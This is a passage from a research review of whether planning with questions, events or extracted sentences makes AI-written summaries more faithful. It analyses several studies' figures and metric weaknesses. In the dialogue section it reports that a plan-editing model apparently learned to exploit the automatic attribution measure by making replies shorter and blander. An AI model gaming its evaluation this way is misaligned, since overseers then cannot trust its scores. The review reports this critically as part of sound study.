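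All three models that wrote a plan first were less faithful than the model without one. The multi-task blueprint model was the most faithful, but it wrote its summaries without a plan, and they contain only 14% of the points in the plans it wrote separately. So its score is not evidence that following a blueprint helps. The multi-task models' clearest advantage is coverage, where they score 10 to 17 points higher than the model without a plan. Learning to list important content may have taught them to include more of it.

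The differences in faithfulness are too small to mean much. Grenander and colleagues print the claims from one generated summary, and there are 31. If that is typical, each percentage is based on about 150 claims, and the margin of error for a difference between two models is roughly

1.96 · √(2 · 0.75 · 0.25 / 150) ≈ 0.10

or 10 percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because one mistake often causes others. The summary with 31 claims has Gravgak injure Campbell instead of Linden, and then has the natives nurse Campbell back to health. By this estimate, chance could explain both the 7-point loss of the end-to-end blueprint model and the 3-point gain of the multi-task one.

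The readers' results also provide a check on the automatic measures, though a rough one, because the readers saw only five stories and the automatic scores cover the whole test set. Across the seven models, the rank correlation with human faithfulness is 0.89 for FineSurE, 0.32 for QAFactEval and 0.18 for AlignScore. AlignScore, the most similar of the three to the entailment score used in 2022, is highest for the model that the readers found least faithful. FineSurE's largest error is ranking the same model fifth instead of last, which is a reason to distrust that model's high FineSurE score on SummScreen.

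### Which link broke

A plan can improve faithfulness only if the source supports the plan and the text follows it. With event plans, the end-to-end model's summaries included more than 90% of the plan points, but the plans contained hallucinations about as often as the summaries did. In the faithfulness formula from the first section, this means that u, the supported share of planned claims, was about the same as v, the supported share of improvised claims, so following the plan more closely makes no difference to faithfulness.

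Grenander and colleagues tested this diagnosis by giving the end-to-end model better plans. They replaced Phi's event plans for the test stories with plans that Claude derived from the reference summaries, and Phi wrote the rest. In a manual check of 115 points from Claude's SQuALITY plans, the reference summaries supported all but two, though the plans missed about a sixth of the summaries' key facts.

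With the substituted plans, faithfulness rose from 74.09 to 84.57 and coverage from 43.15 to 74.19. Both scores were higher than any other model's in the human evaluation. The rise in faithfulness is about as large as the margin of error, but its direction fits the diagnosis.

This is an upper bound on what better planning could do for this model, because the plans came from summaries by people who had read the stories. A new story would not come with such a summary. The coverage figure is especially inflated because the readers could consult the reference summaries when they listed a story's main events, so the plans contained much of what the coverage test looked for. Phi also no longer had to generate a plan, which left more output tokens for the summary. That alone could account for part of the gain in coverage and much of the rise in ROUGE-1 from 39.10 to 48.57.

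About 15% of the claims were still wrong. The summaries included 87.77% of Claude's plan points, but that figure doesn't show how many of their claims came from the plan. The formula gives a rough idea. Suppose the story supports 98% of the planned claims and 74% of those the model adds, about the same rate as before. Then

0.846 = 0.98·w + 0.74·(1 − w)

and w, the share of claims that come from the plan, is about 0.44. More than half of the summary would be improvised. This is plausible, since a plan with 14 short points can't supply a summary with 31 claims. It also fits the researchers' observation that the model tended to follow the plan and then "veer off into hallucinated generation".

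Other small models also become less reliable towards the end of a long text. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided long summaries into five equal parts and scored the claims in each with an entailment classifier. When Llama 3.1 8B summarised Wikipedia articles of about 8,000 tokens, the average score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. Human-written news summaries did not show the same decline, nor did those by Mistral 7B, one of the models tested. The models whose scores fell paid more attention to their own earlier output as the text grew longer.

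Yang and colleagues did not test planning, but if the decline depends on how much a model has already written, an end-to-end plan could make it worse, because the model writes the whole plan before it starts the summary. In their experiments, summarising the source in pieces and merging the results raised the score of the last part from 0.64 to 0.75.

### Plans that crowd out the summary

The end-to-end models could write at most 768 tokens for the plan and summary together. An average SQuALITY reference summary takes up 591 tokens, which leaves 177 for the plan, but Claude's training plans could be up to 400 tokens long. The models sometimes wrote such long plans that they reached the limit soon after starting the summary. This explains why all three covered fewer of the main events than the model without a plan, and why their ROUGE-1 scores on SQuALITY were more than 10 points lower. Narayan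 and colleagues had seen the same problem on SummScreen with a limit of 512 tokens. Grenander and colleagues also tried 1,024 tokens but settled on 768, so a higher limit was apparently not an easy solution.

The end-to-end blueprint model sometimes failed in another way, by presenting its question-answer pairs almost unchanged as the summary. A copied plan keeps all its errors. It is also a list of isolated details, which may be most of what a reader needs in a short answer about a car or a dog breed but leaves out the connections between events in a story. Only 72.27% of this model's claims also appeared in a reference summary, compared with 82% to 89% for the other models that wrote their own plans or used none.

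### How far this contradicts the 2022 result

On SummScreen, the dataset that both studies used, only Google's iterative model had a much higher entailment score than the model without a plan. Grenander and colleagues tested the other two designs, end-to-end and multi-task, and also found no convincing gain. They tried the iterative design only with event plans and dropped it when it scored poorly, so they never tested it with question-answer plans.

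The studies differ in other ways that could affect the results.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LongT5, 3 billion parameters | Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion parameters |
| Source text read | 4,096 tokens | About 8,000 tokens |
| Question generator | 11 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Planned answers | Names and noun phrases | Names, dates and quantities |
| Summary in the multi-task model | Follows a list of answers | Written without a plan |
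| Evidence on faithfulness | One entailment classifier | Three automatic measures; five stories checked by hand |

The smaller question generator may have produced worse training blueprints. Leaving out ordinary noun phrases also removes answers such as "a musical medallion", which can matter more to a plot than a date. Fifty stories are also very few to learn summary planning from, though this can't explain the results on SummScreen. Grenander and colleagues also tried LongT5 but left it out because its summaries were so poor on both datasets. Their study therefore tests the same idea on a different model and is not a replication.

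It includes a claim-by-claim check, which the 2022 study lacks. The check covers only five stories, but its result makes the 2022 gains less convincing. The iterative model's lead on SummScreen could be real, but confirming it would require the same kind of check by hand.

### Mixed results in dialogue

An earlier study of chatbots found that automatic scores and human judgements can disagree about planning. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) trained T5-base, a small model, to continue conversations using a given Wikipedia passage. A good reply has to be faithful to the passage, which they call attribution, and also fit the conversation. These goals conflict because a bot that just recites the passage is faithful but ignores the other person.

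Their three types of plan contain no questions. One lists keywords for the reply, another describes its features, such as its emotion and how closely it should follow the passage, and the third combines the two. A separate model can then edit the plan up to nine times. It was trained by comparing the plans for training replies that had the best and worst automatic scores. In the table, the automatic score is 1 for copying the passage and 0 for ignoring it. The human score is the share of replies that raters judged fully supported.

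| Plan | Automatic attribution | Human attribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.880 |
| Keywords | 0.595 | 0.873 |
| Keywords, edited | 0.660 | 0.867 |
| Features | 0.543 | 0.830 |
| Features, edited | 0.802 | 0.870 |
| Both | 0.520 | 0.837 |
| Both, edited | 0.648 | 0.813 |

Without editing, every type of plan lowered the automatic score, and none beat the plain model in the human ratings. Editing raised all three automatic scores, but human-rated attribution rose only for the feature plans and fell slightly for the others. The human ratings cover 100 replies, with a standard error of about 0.02, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

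Chawla and colleagues suspect that the editor learned to exploit weaknesses in the automatic measures, partly by making replies shorter and blander. In one example, the bot's original reply said that it wasn't sure and that iguanas vary in length. The edited reply said "yes" and gave the same fact. The same problem could affect the 2022 deletion experiments, where an entailment classifier was also the only evidence that editing the plans made the summaries more faithful.

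The study is weaker evidence about blueprints themselves. The model received a short passage that a person had already selected, so it had little content left to choose. Keyword plans, like entity chains, don't state how the words are related.

### Later tests

No later study has repeated the SQuALITY experiment with a larger human evaluation. The closest comparison, by Du and colleagues, uses reports and meetings instead of stories. Their own method plans with sentences from the source, but they also tested SumCoT, in which the model answers guiding questions about the document's main people and events, then writes a summary using the answers. None of the models was trained to do this. The table shows the percentage of claims that GPT-4o-mini rated as supported, first without a plan and then with SumCoT.

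| Model | Government reports | Meeting transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.80 → 86.27 | 71.62 → 81.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.99 → 90.14 | 81.57 → 84.79 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.33 → 89.96 | 80.02 → 80.39 |

The gains are large for Llama, which had the fewest supported claims without a plan, and close to zero for the largest model. But on the reports, SumCoT's scores on SummaC, an entailment measure, are three to five points lower for all three models. So small models sometimes benefit from questions, but the result again depends on the measure.

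Researchers have continued to develop event plans for stories. In *S^2tory* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o selects from film scripts only the events without which a character's development would no longer make sense. A model with 7 billion parameters learns to select events in the same way, and one with 0.5 billion writes the summary from them. The smaller model isn't given the script, so it can't correct a false event in the plan. The system scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1 than LED, the earlier summariser with the best ROUGE-1 in the comparison (45.98 against 44.85), but lower on ROUGE-2 (7.93 against 9.83). Lu and colleagues also had language models judge the events selected from a set of books. The judges approved about 85% of the events, but they assessed whether each event was essential to the story, not whether it was true to the text. The study does not measure the faithfulness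 of the summaries.

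## Prompting large models to ask and answer before they write

A large language model can write a blueprint without special training when prompted to ask questions about a document, answer them and then write the summary. SumCoT, from the previous section, does this with a fixed list of guiding questions. Unlike the fine-tuned Google models, a prompted model needs no training blueprints, so it doesn't have to learn its plans from reference summaries that contain unsupported details.

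If d is the document, q the questions, a the answers and s the summary, the steps have the probability

p(q, a, s | d) = p(q | d) · p(a | d, q) · p(s | d, q, a)

The answering step is the best reason to expect fewer hallucinations, because each question points the model to one part of the document and the prompt can instruct it to answer only from there. But when the model writes the final text, it can still repeat a wrong answer or add claims of its own, as the trained models did.

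### Questions chosen in advance

*QA-prompting* (Sinha, 2025) is meant to keep models from neglecting the middle of long documents. The model answers questions about the document first, so the important facts are in its own recent output when it starts the summary.

The method starts with ten general questions on subjects such as the topic, key points, timeline and tone. For each model and type of text, Sinha had the model answer every question and calculated what share of the answer's words also occurred in the reference summary. Up to five of the highest-scoring questions went into the final prompt, along with a few worked examples from the same dataset. The model wrote the answers and the summary in a single call.

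Sinha tested this on 7,200 texts, including news articles, dialogues, product reviews and research papers. The table shows ROUGE-L for six open models without instruction tuning.

| Model | Worked examples only | Worked examples and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21.19 | 23.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.20 | 27.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.90 | 26.92 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.67 | 35.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.32 | 34.14 |
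| Gemma 3 12B | 32.91 | 38.92 |

The gains of 9% to 30% are in overlap with the reference summaries. The only other measure, BERTScore, also compares the generated summaries with the references, but by the meaning of words instead of their spelling. Neither measure uses the source, so the results don't support Sinha's description of the generated summaries as "factually accurate".

Sinha's way of choosing questions also favours higher ROUGE scores. When Mistral got the same questions for every type of text, it scored 31.44, less than a point above its score without questions. Questions chosen separately for each type raised the score to 35.92. Most of Mistral's gain therefore came from finding questions whose answers share words with the references. Gemma reached 36.76 with the same questions for every type, so choosing them separately mattered less. Sinha also appears to have used the test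 texts to choose the questions and how many to ask, which would inflate all the gains.

One of Sinha's examples shows that ROUGE is a poor measure of faithfulness. A caller asks an information service for a restaurant that sells only drinks and snacks, then asks for its address and phone number. Mistral's summary includes the sentence "You don't care about the area," although the caller never mentions the area. The summary still gets a perfect score of 100 because the reference contains the same sentence. Mistral probably learned the phrase from the worked examples, which include reference summaries. A model can therefore pick up unsupported statements from worked examples, a problem that prompting seemed to avoid.

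In another example, an article describes a small fire in a university laboratory. When asked for the topic, Gemma answered that a large fire had occurred. Its summary left out the size of the fire but stated that hundreds of students had to leave because they risked inhaling chemicals. The article mentions hundreds of people and a check for leaks, but it doesn't mention students or inhalation.

### Questions written for each document

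In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang measured faithfulness. They compared eight prompting strategies with a plain prompt on GPT-4.1, and also gave the plain prompt to three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5. Each system summarised 100 texts from each of eight datasets.

The question-answer strategy takes three calls. In the first, GPT-4.1 writes four to eight questions specific to the document. In the second, it answers them using only the document and rates its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. In the third, the model receives the document, questions and answers, with instructions to use the answers as a guide to what to cover and to follow the document if the two disagree.

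| Average over eight datasets | Plain prompt | Question-answer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, no worked examples | 72.18 | 62.06 |
| AlignScore, two worked examples | 57.58 | 62.67 |
| SummaC, no worked examples | 34.13 | 32.11 |
| SummaC, two worked examples | 35.27 | 31.95 |

Adding worked examples lowers the plain prompt's AlignScore by almost 15 points, although its SummaC score rises slightly. The question-answer prompt's AlignScore hardly changes. This is why, on AlignScore, the questions seem to hurt without examples and help with them.

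Some of the published figures can't be right. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model first identify the important entities, dates and events internally. Its faithfulness scores are identical with and without worked examples on all eight datasets, although its ROUGE scores differ. With two examples, o1 also has the same scores as chain-of-thought prompting on three datasets.

Another problem is that scores on a single dataset can vary widely. On Multi-News, a collection of related news articles, eight of the twelve systems have an AlignScore of 87 to 90 without worked examples, and the other four score 34 to 52. With two examples, all twelve score between 19 and 51.

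The most likely explanation is a labelling mistake. The eight high-scoring rows seem to list the datasets alphabetically, under headings in a different order. For example, without examples in the prompt, self-consistency, a strategy that picks the best of several summaries, has SummaC scores of 38.65, 28.47 and 35.72 under the headings SAMSum, Reddit and WikiHow. With two examples, the scores under those headings are 25.14, 25.33 and 32.52. But the scores for BookSum, CNN/DailyMail and Multi-News, which come second, third and fourth alphabetically, are 38.42, 29.43 and 35.39, almost the same as the first set. The SummaC scores in the other seven rows also fit the alphabetical order.

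The order of the columns doesn't affect the overall averages, but it does affect comparisons on single datasets and on groups of short or long documents. The eight affected rows include the plain prompt without examples but not the question-answer prompt. The next table gives AlignScore with the plain prompt's scores moved to the datasets they most likely belong to. Rerunning the study's public code would show whether this correction is right.

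| Dataset | No examples, plain → question-answer | Two examples, plain → question-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 83.49 → 29.66 | 26.07 → 26.94 |
| Multi-News | 40.70 → 33.61 | 18.87 → 40.98 |
| BookSum (novels) | 72.44 → 72.69 | 66.56 → 69.07 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 45.56 → 40.70 | 47.12 → 37.25 |
| Reddit (posts) | 56.25 → 56.02 | 29.35 → 55.43 |
| SAMSum (chats) | 86.84 → 88.32 | 85.05 → 86.88 |
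| WikiHow (instructions) | 93.78 → 76.86 | 89.11 → 85.87 |
| SciGen (tables) | 98.38 → 98.63 | 98.50 → 98.91 |

Two thirds of the loss without examples comes from the scientific papers, and leaving them out shrinks the average loss from 10.1 points to 3.9. AlignScore looks unreliable on these papers. Self-consistency scored only 6 on them without examples and 8 with two, but human annotators rated its summaries of papers 4.20 out of 5 for faithfulness, slightly higher than the plain prompt's 4.15.

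The gain with two examples comes almost entirely from Reddit and Multi-News, where the plain prompt did much worse with the examples than without them. GPT-4.1 may have imitated unsupported details in the example summaries, as Mistral probably did with the restaurant. But the plain prompt's SummaC score rose on Reddit and fell only slightly on Multi-News, so this explanation is uncertain.

On SummaC, with the same correction, the question-answer prompt scores more consistently lower than the plain prompt, trailing in 15 of 16 comparisons by one to five points. Without examples, the two kinds of summary depart from the source's wording to the same degree, so more copying by the plain prompt doesn't explain the gap. Length could, since the question-answer summaries average 42% of the source's length, compared with 29% for the plain ones. The questions could also contribute, because the prompt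 suggests asking about "challenges" and "insights", which many documents never state, so the model may have to infer an answer.

Nobody rated the question-answer summaries by hand, so it is unclear whether their lower SummaC scores reflect real errors. The G-Eval scores don't resolve this, since both prompts averaged 4.97 out of 5 for faithfulness. The question-answer summaries scored much lower for completeness, with 1.93 against the plain prompt's 4.94 on Multi-News and 2.03 against 4.92 on BookSum. A handful of questions may cover too little of a long source, but without worked examples, the question-answer prompt's ROUGE scores on these two datasets were no lower than the plain prompt's. With two examples, its ROUGE scores were about a point lower on BookSum.

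### Comparison with built-in reasoning

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its answer even when the prompt doesn't ask for a plan. In the study by Yuan and Zhang, GPT-5 with a plain prompt had the highest average faithfulness scores of all systems. Its AlignScore was 72.86 without worked examples, about 11 points above GPT-4.1 with the question-answer prompt, and 70.04 with two examples, about 7 points above.

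That comparison changes the model as well as the method. GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt and no examples already scored within a point of GPT-5 on both AlignScore and SummaC. Human annotators saw a larger difference between these two, grading GPT-5 higher for faithfulness (4.42 against 4.22) and completeness (4.48 against 3.82) but lower for conciseness (3.17 against 4.03). Yuan and Zhang did not give GPT-5 the question-answer prompts, so their results don't show whether a visible plan adds anything to built-in reasoning.

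More reasoning did not make GPT-5 more faithful. When Yuan and Zhang raised its reasoning setting from minimal to high on WikiHow, SciGen and the scientific papers, AlignScore fell steeply, SummaC fell slightly, and overlap with the reference summaries hardly changed. AlignScore was erratic on the papers, so the smaller fall in SummaC is probably the better guide. Yuan and Zhang suspect that the model "over-thinks" and fills gaps that a summary should leave unfilled.

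Intermediate steps can distort a source. A WikiHow guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks recommends a length of two to three inches for cooking and allows longer sticks for eating raw. One of the eight strategies, which summarises a document in pieces and then merges the results, gave two to three inches as the length for all sticks. GPT-5 and the plain prompt kept the distinction. A question-answer plan could lose it in the same way, with a pair such as "How long should the sticks be? Two to three inches."

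Newer models still have room to improve at summarization. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five datasets. Human annotators ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They also rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale, but found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent.

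The human summaries still scored higher on both content grades when the models received chain-of-thought or self-correction prompts. Neither kind of prompt asks the model to plan with questions, and there seems to be no published test of question-first prompting on models of this generation. The results from GPT-4.1 and smaller models may not carry over to them, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has less to gain from a plan but may also write better questions.

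### Plans made of source sentences

A prompted plan can also consist of sentences from the document, as in HiGen (highlight-guided generation), the method by Du and colleagues mentioned earlier. In the two-call version, the model first lists about 30 sentences. The second prompt instructs it to base the summary only on that list, although it still has the document. The highlights need not be exact quotations. In meeting transcripts, the model often turns an exchange into a short statement that keeps the speaker's name.

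The table compares HiGen with SumCoT's question plan on long government reports. It also includes plans by LexRank, an older program that picks the sentences most central to a document. Each cell gives the SummaC score, then the percentage of claims that GPT-4o-mini judged the source to support.

| Model | No plan | Questions (SumCoT) | Highlights (HiGen) | Sentences picked by LexRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
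| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.48 / 78.80 | 50.53 / 86.27 | 65.68 / 83.38 | 64.24 / 77.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.97 / 89.99 | 43.92 / 90.14 | 65.73 / 91.07 | 59.02 / 88.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.14 / 90.33 | 43.48 / 89.96 | 60.82 / 89.98 | 56.19 / 87.67 |

Highlights beat questions by 15 to 22 points on SummaC. The two plans are within a point of each other on the share of supported claims for the Qwen models, and questions do better on that measure for Llama. The LexRank results suggest why the measures disagree. LexRank plans raised SummaC by 8 to 11 points for every model but slightly lowered the share of supported claims. SummaC compares single sentences, so a summary probably scores higher when it stays close to the sentences in its plan, even if it makes as many unsupported claims as before.

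Highlights have a clearer advantage in content. Qwen3-8B's summaries averaged 709 tokens with highlights and 307 with questions, at about the same rate of supported claims. Du and colleagues read 20 examples from each dataset and found that SumCoT's summaries were clearly structured but often left out who said what, technical details and the reasons for decisions. SumCoT's fixed questions about people and events don't cover these. On the meeting transcripts, the rate of supported claims was 1.5 and 3 points higher with highlights than with questions for the two Qwen models, but 5 points lower for Llama.

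GPT-4.1 gained less from planning with extracted sentences. When Yuan and Zhang tested this strategy, annotators rated its summaries less faithful than the plain prompt's (3.98 against 4.22) and much less complete (2.77 against 3.82). In the vegetable example, the extracted sentences left out the final cutting step, so the summary did too.

### Writing from memory

When a model writes without a source, the answers in its plan come from memory. Asking for each fact separately could still help, because an early mistake in a long text can influence everything after it. The probability of an answer a to a separate question q is p(a | q), which doesn't depend on earlier text.

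*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a whole biography to match. Repeated attempts produced similar biographies, so the story looked reliable. But when asked about the profession in a new session, the model gave inconsistent answers.

They then measured how often this happens. A program split long answers into claims and had the same model write up to three questions about each claim. The model answered these questions without seeing the long answer, then estimated how far the new answers contradicted it. For biographies, the average contradiction rate was 7% for GPT-4o and 32% for the weakest of the five models, a version of Mistral. For better-known topics, the rates were 3% and 9%. These figures measure inconsistency rather than error, because a contradiction doesn't show which answer is right.

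*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) checked which answers were right. Its test, SLAQ, contains 3,000 factual questions, five on each of 600 Wikipedia topics. Sixteen models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, answered each question separately and again as part of one long request combining all five questions on the topic. All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately.

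In the long answers, average accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Part of this decline could come from the order of the questions. A language model wrote them from Wikipedia articles, and if it tended to start with well-known facts, the later ones would be harder in either format. A correct answer was also more likely after a run of correct ones and less likely after a run of errors. The researchers call this momentum, but a model that knows some topics better than others would produce the same runs even if its answers didn't influence each other.

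The possible gain from separate questions is limited. For any model,

accuracy alone − accuracy in the long answer = (share right only alone) − (share right only in the long answer)

In SLAQ, the answers in the two formats were either both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of facts with almost every model. Asking separately can change the result only for the remaining quarter or so, and for some of those facts the long answer was correct.

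*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct evidence on keeping answers separate. In this earlier method, a model writes a draft, asks questions about the draft's claims, answers them and then revises. The study varied what the model could see when it answered. The questions are not a blueprint, because they come after the draft.

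In one example, a list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. Asked where Clinton was born, the model answered Chicago and left her out of the revised list. The table shows results for Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, on 56 requests of this kind. Precision is the share of listed names that are correct.

| Version | Correct names per list | Wrong names per list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
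| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 0.17 |
| Answers written with the draft in view | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Answers written together, without the draft | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Each answer written in its own call | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.32 |

Hiding the draft helped, but giving each question a separate call brought no further gain here. All three versions worked mainly by deleting names, and they deleted about a third of the correct names along with the wrong ones. But on 418 factual questions with several short answers, the version with separate calls raised both precision (from 0.40 to 0.50) and the share of correct answers found (from 0.38 to 0.46).

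This result is also relevant to question-first prompts. Sinha's method writes all the answers in one continuous output, and Yuan and Zhang's second call answers every question together, so an early wrong answer can influence later ones. Separate calls would prevent this but would require one call per question.

Answering questions separately can't correct a fact that the model learned wrongly or never learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm a wrong answer for this reason, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. In SLAQ, every model got more facts wrong in both formats than right in both. The model needs outside evidence for those facts, and a plan can provide it only if its questions are also used to guide a search.
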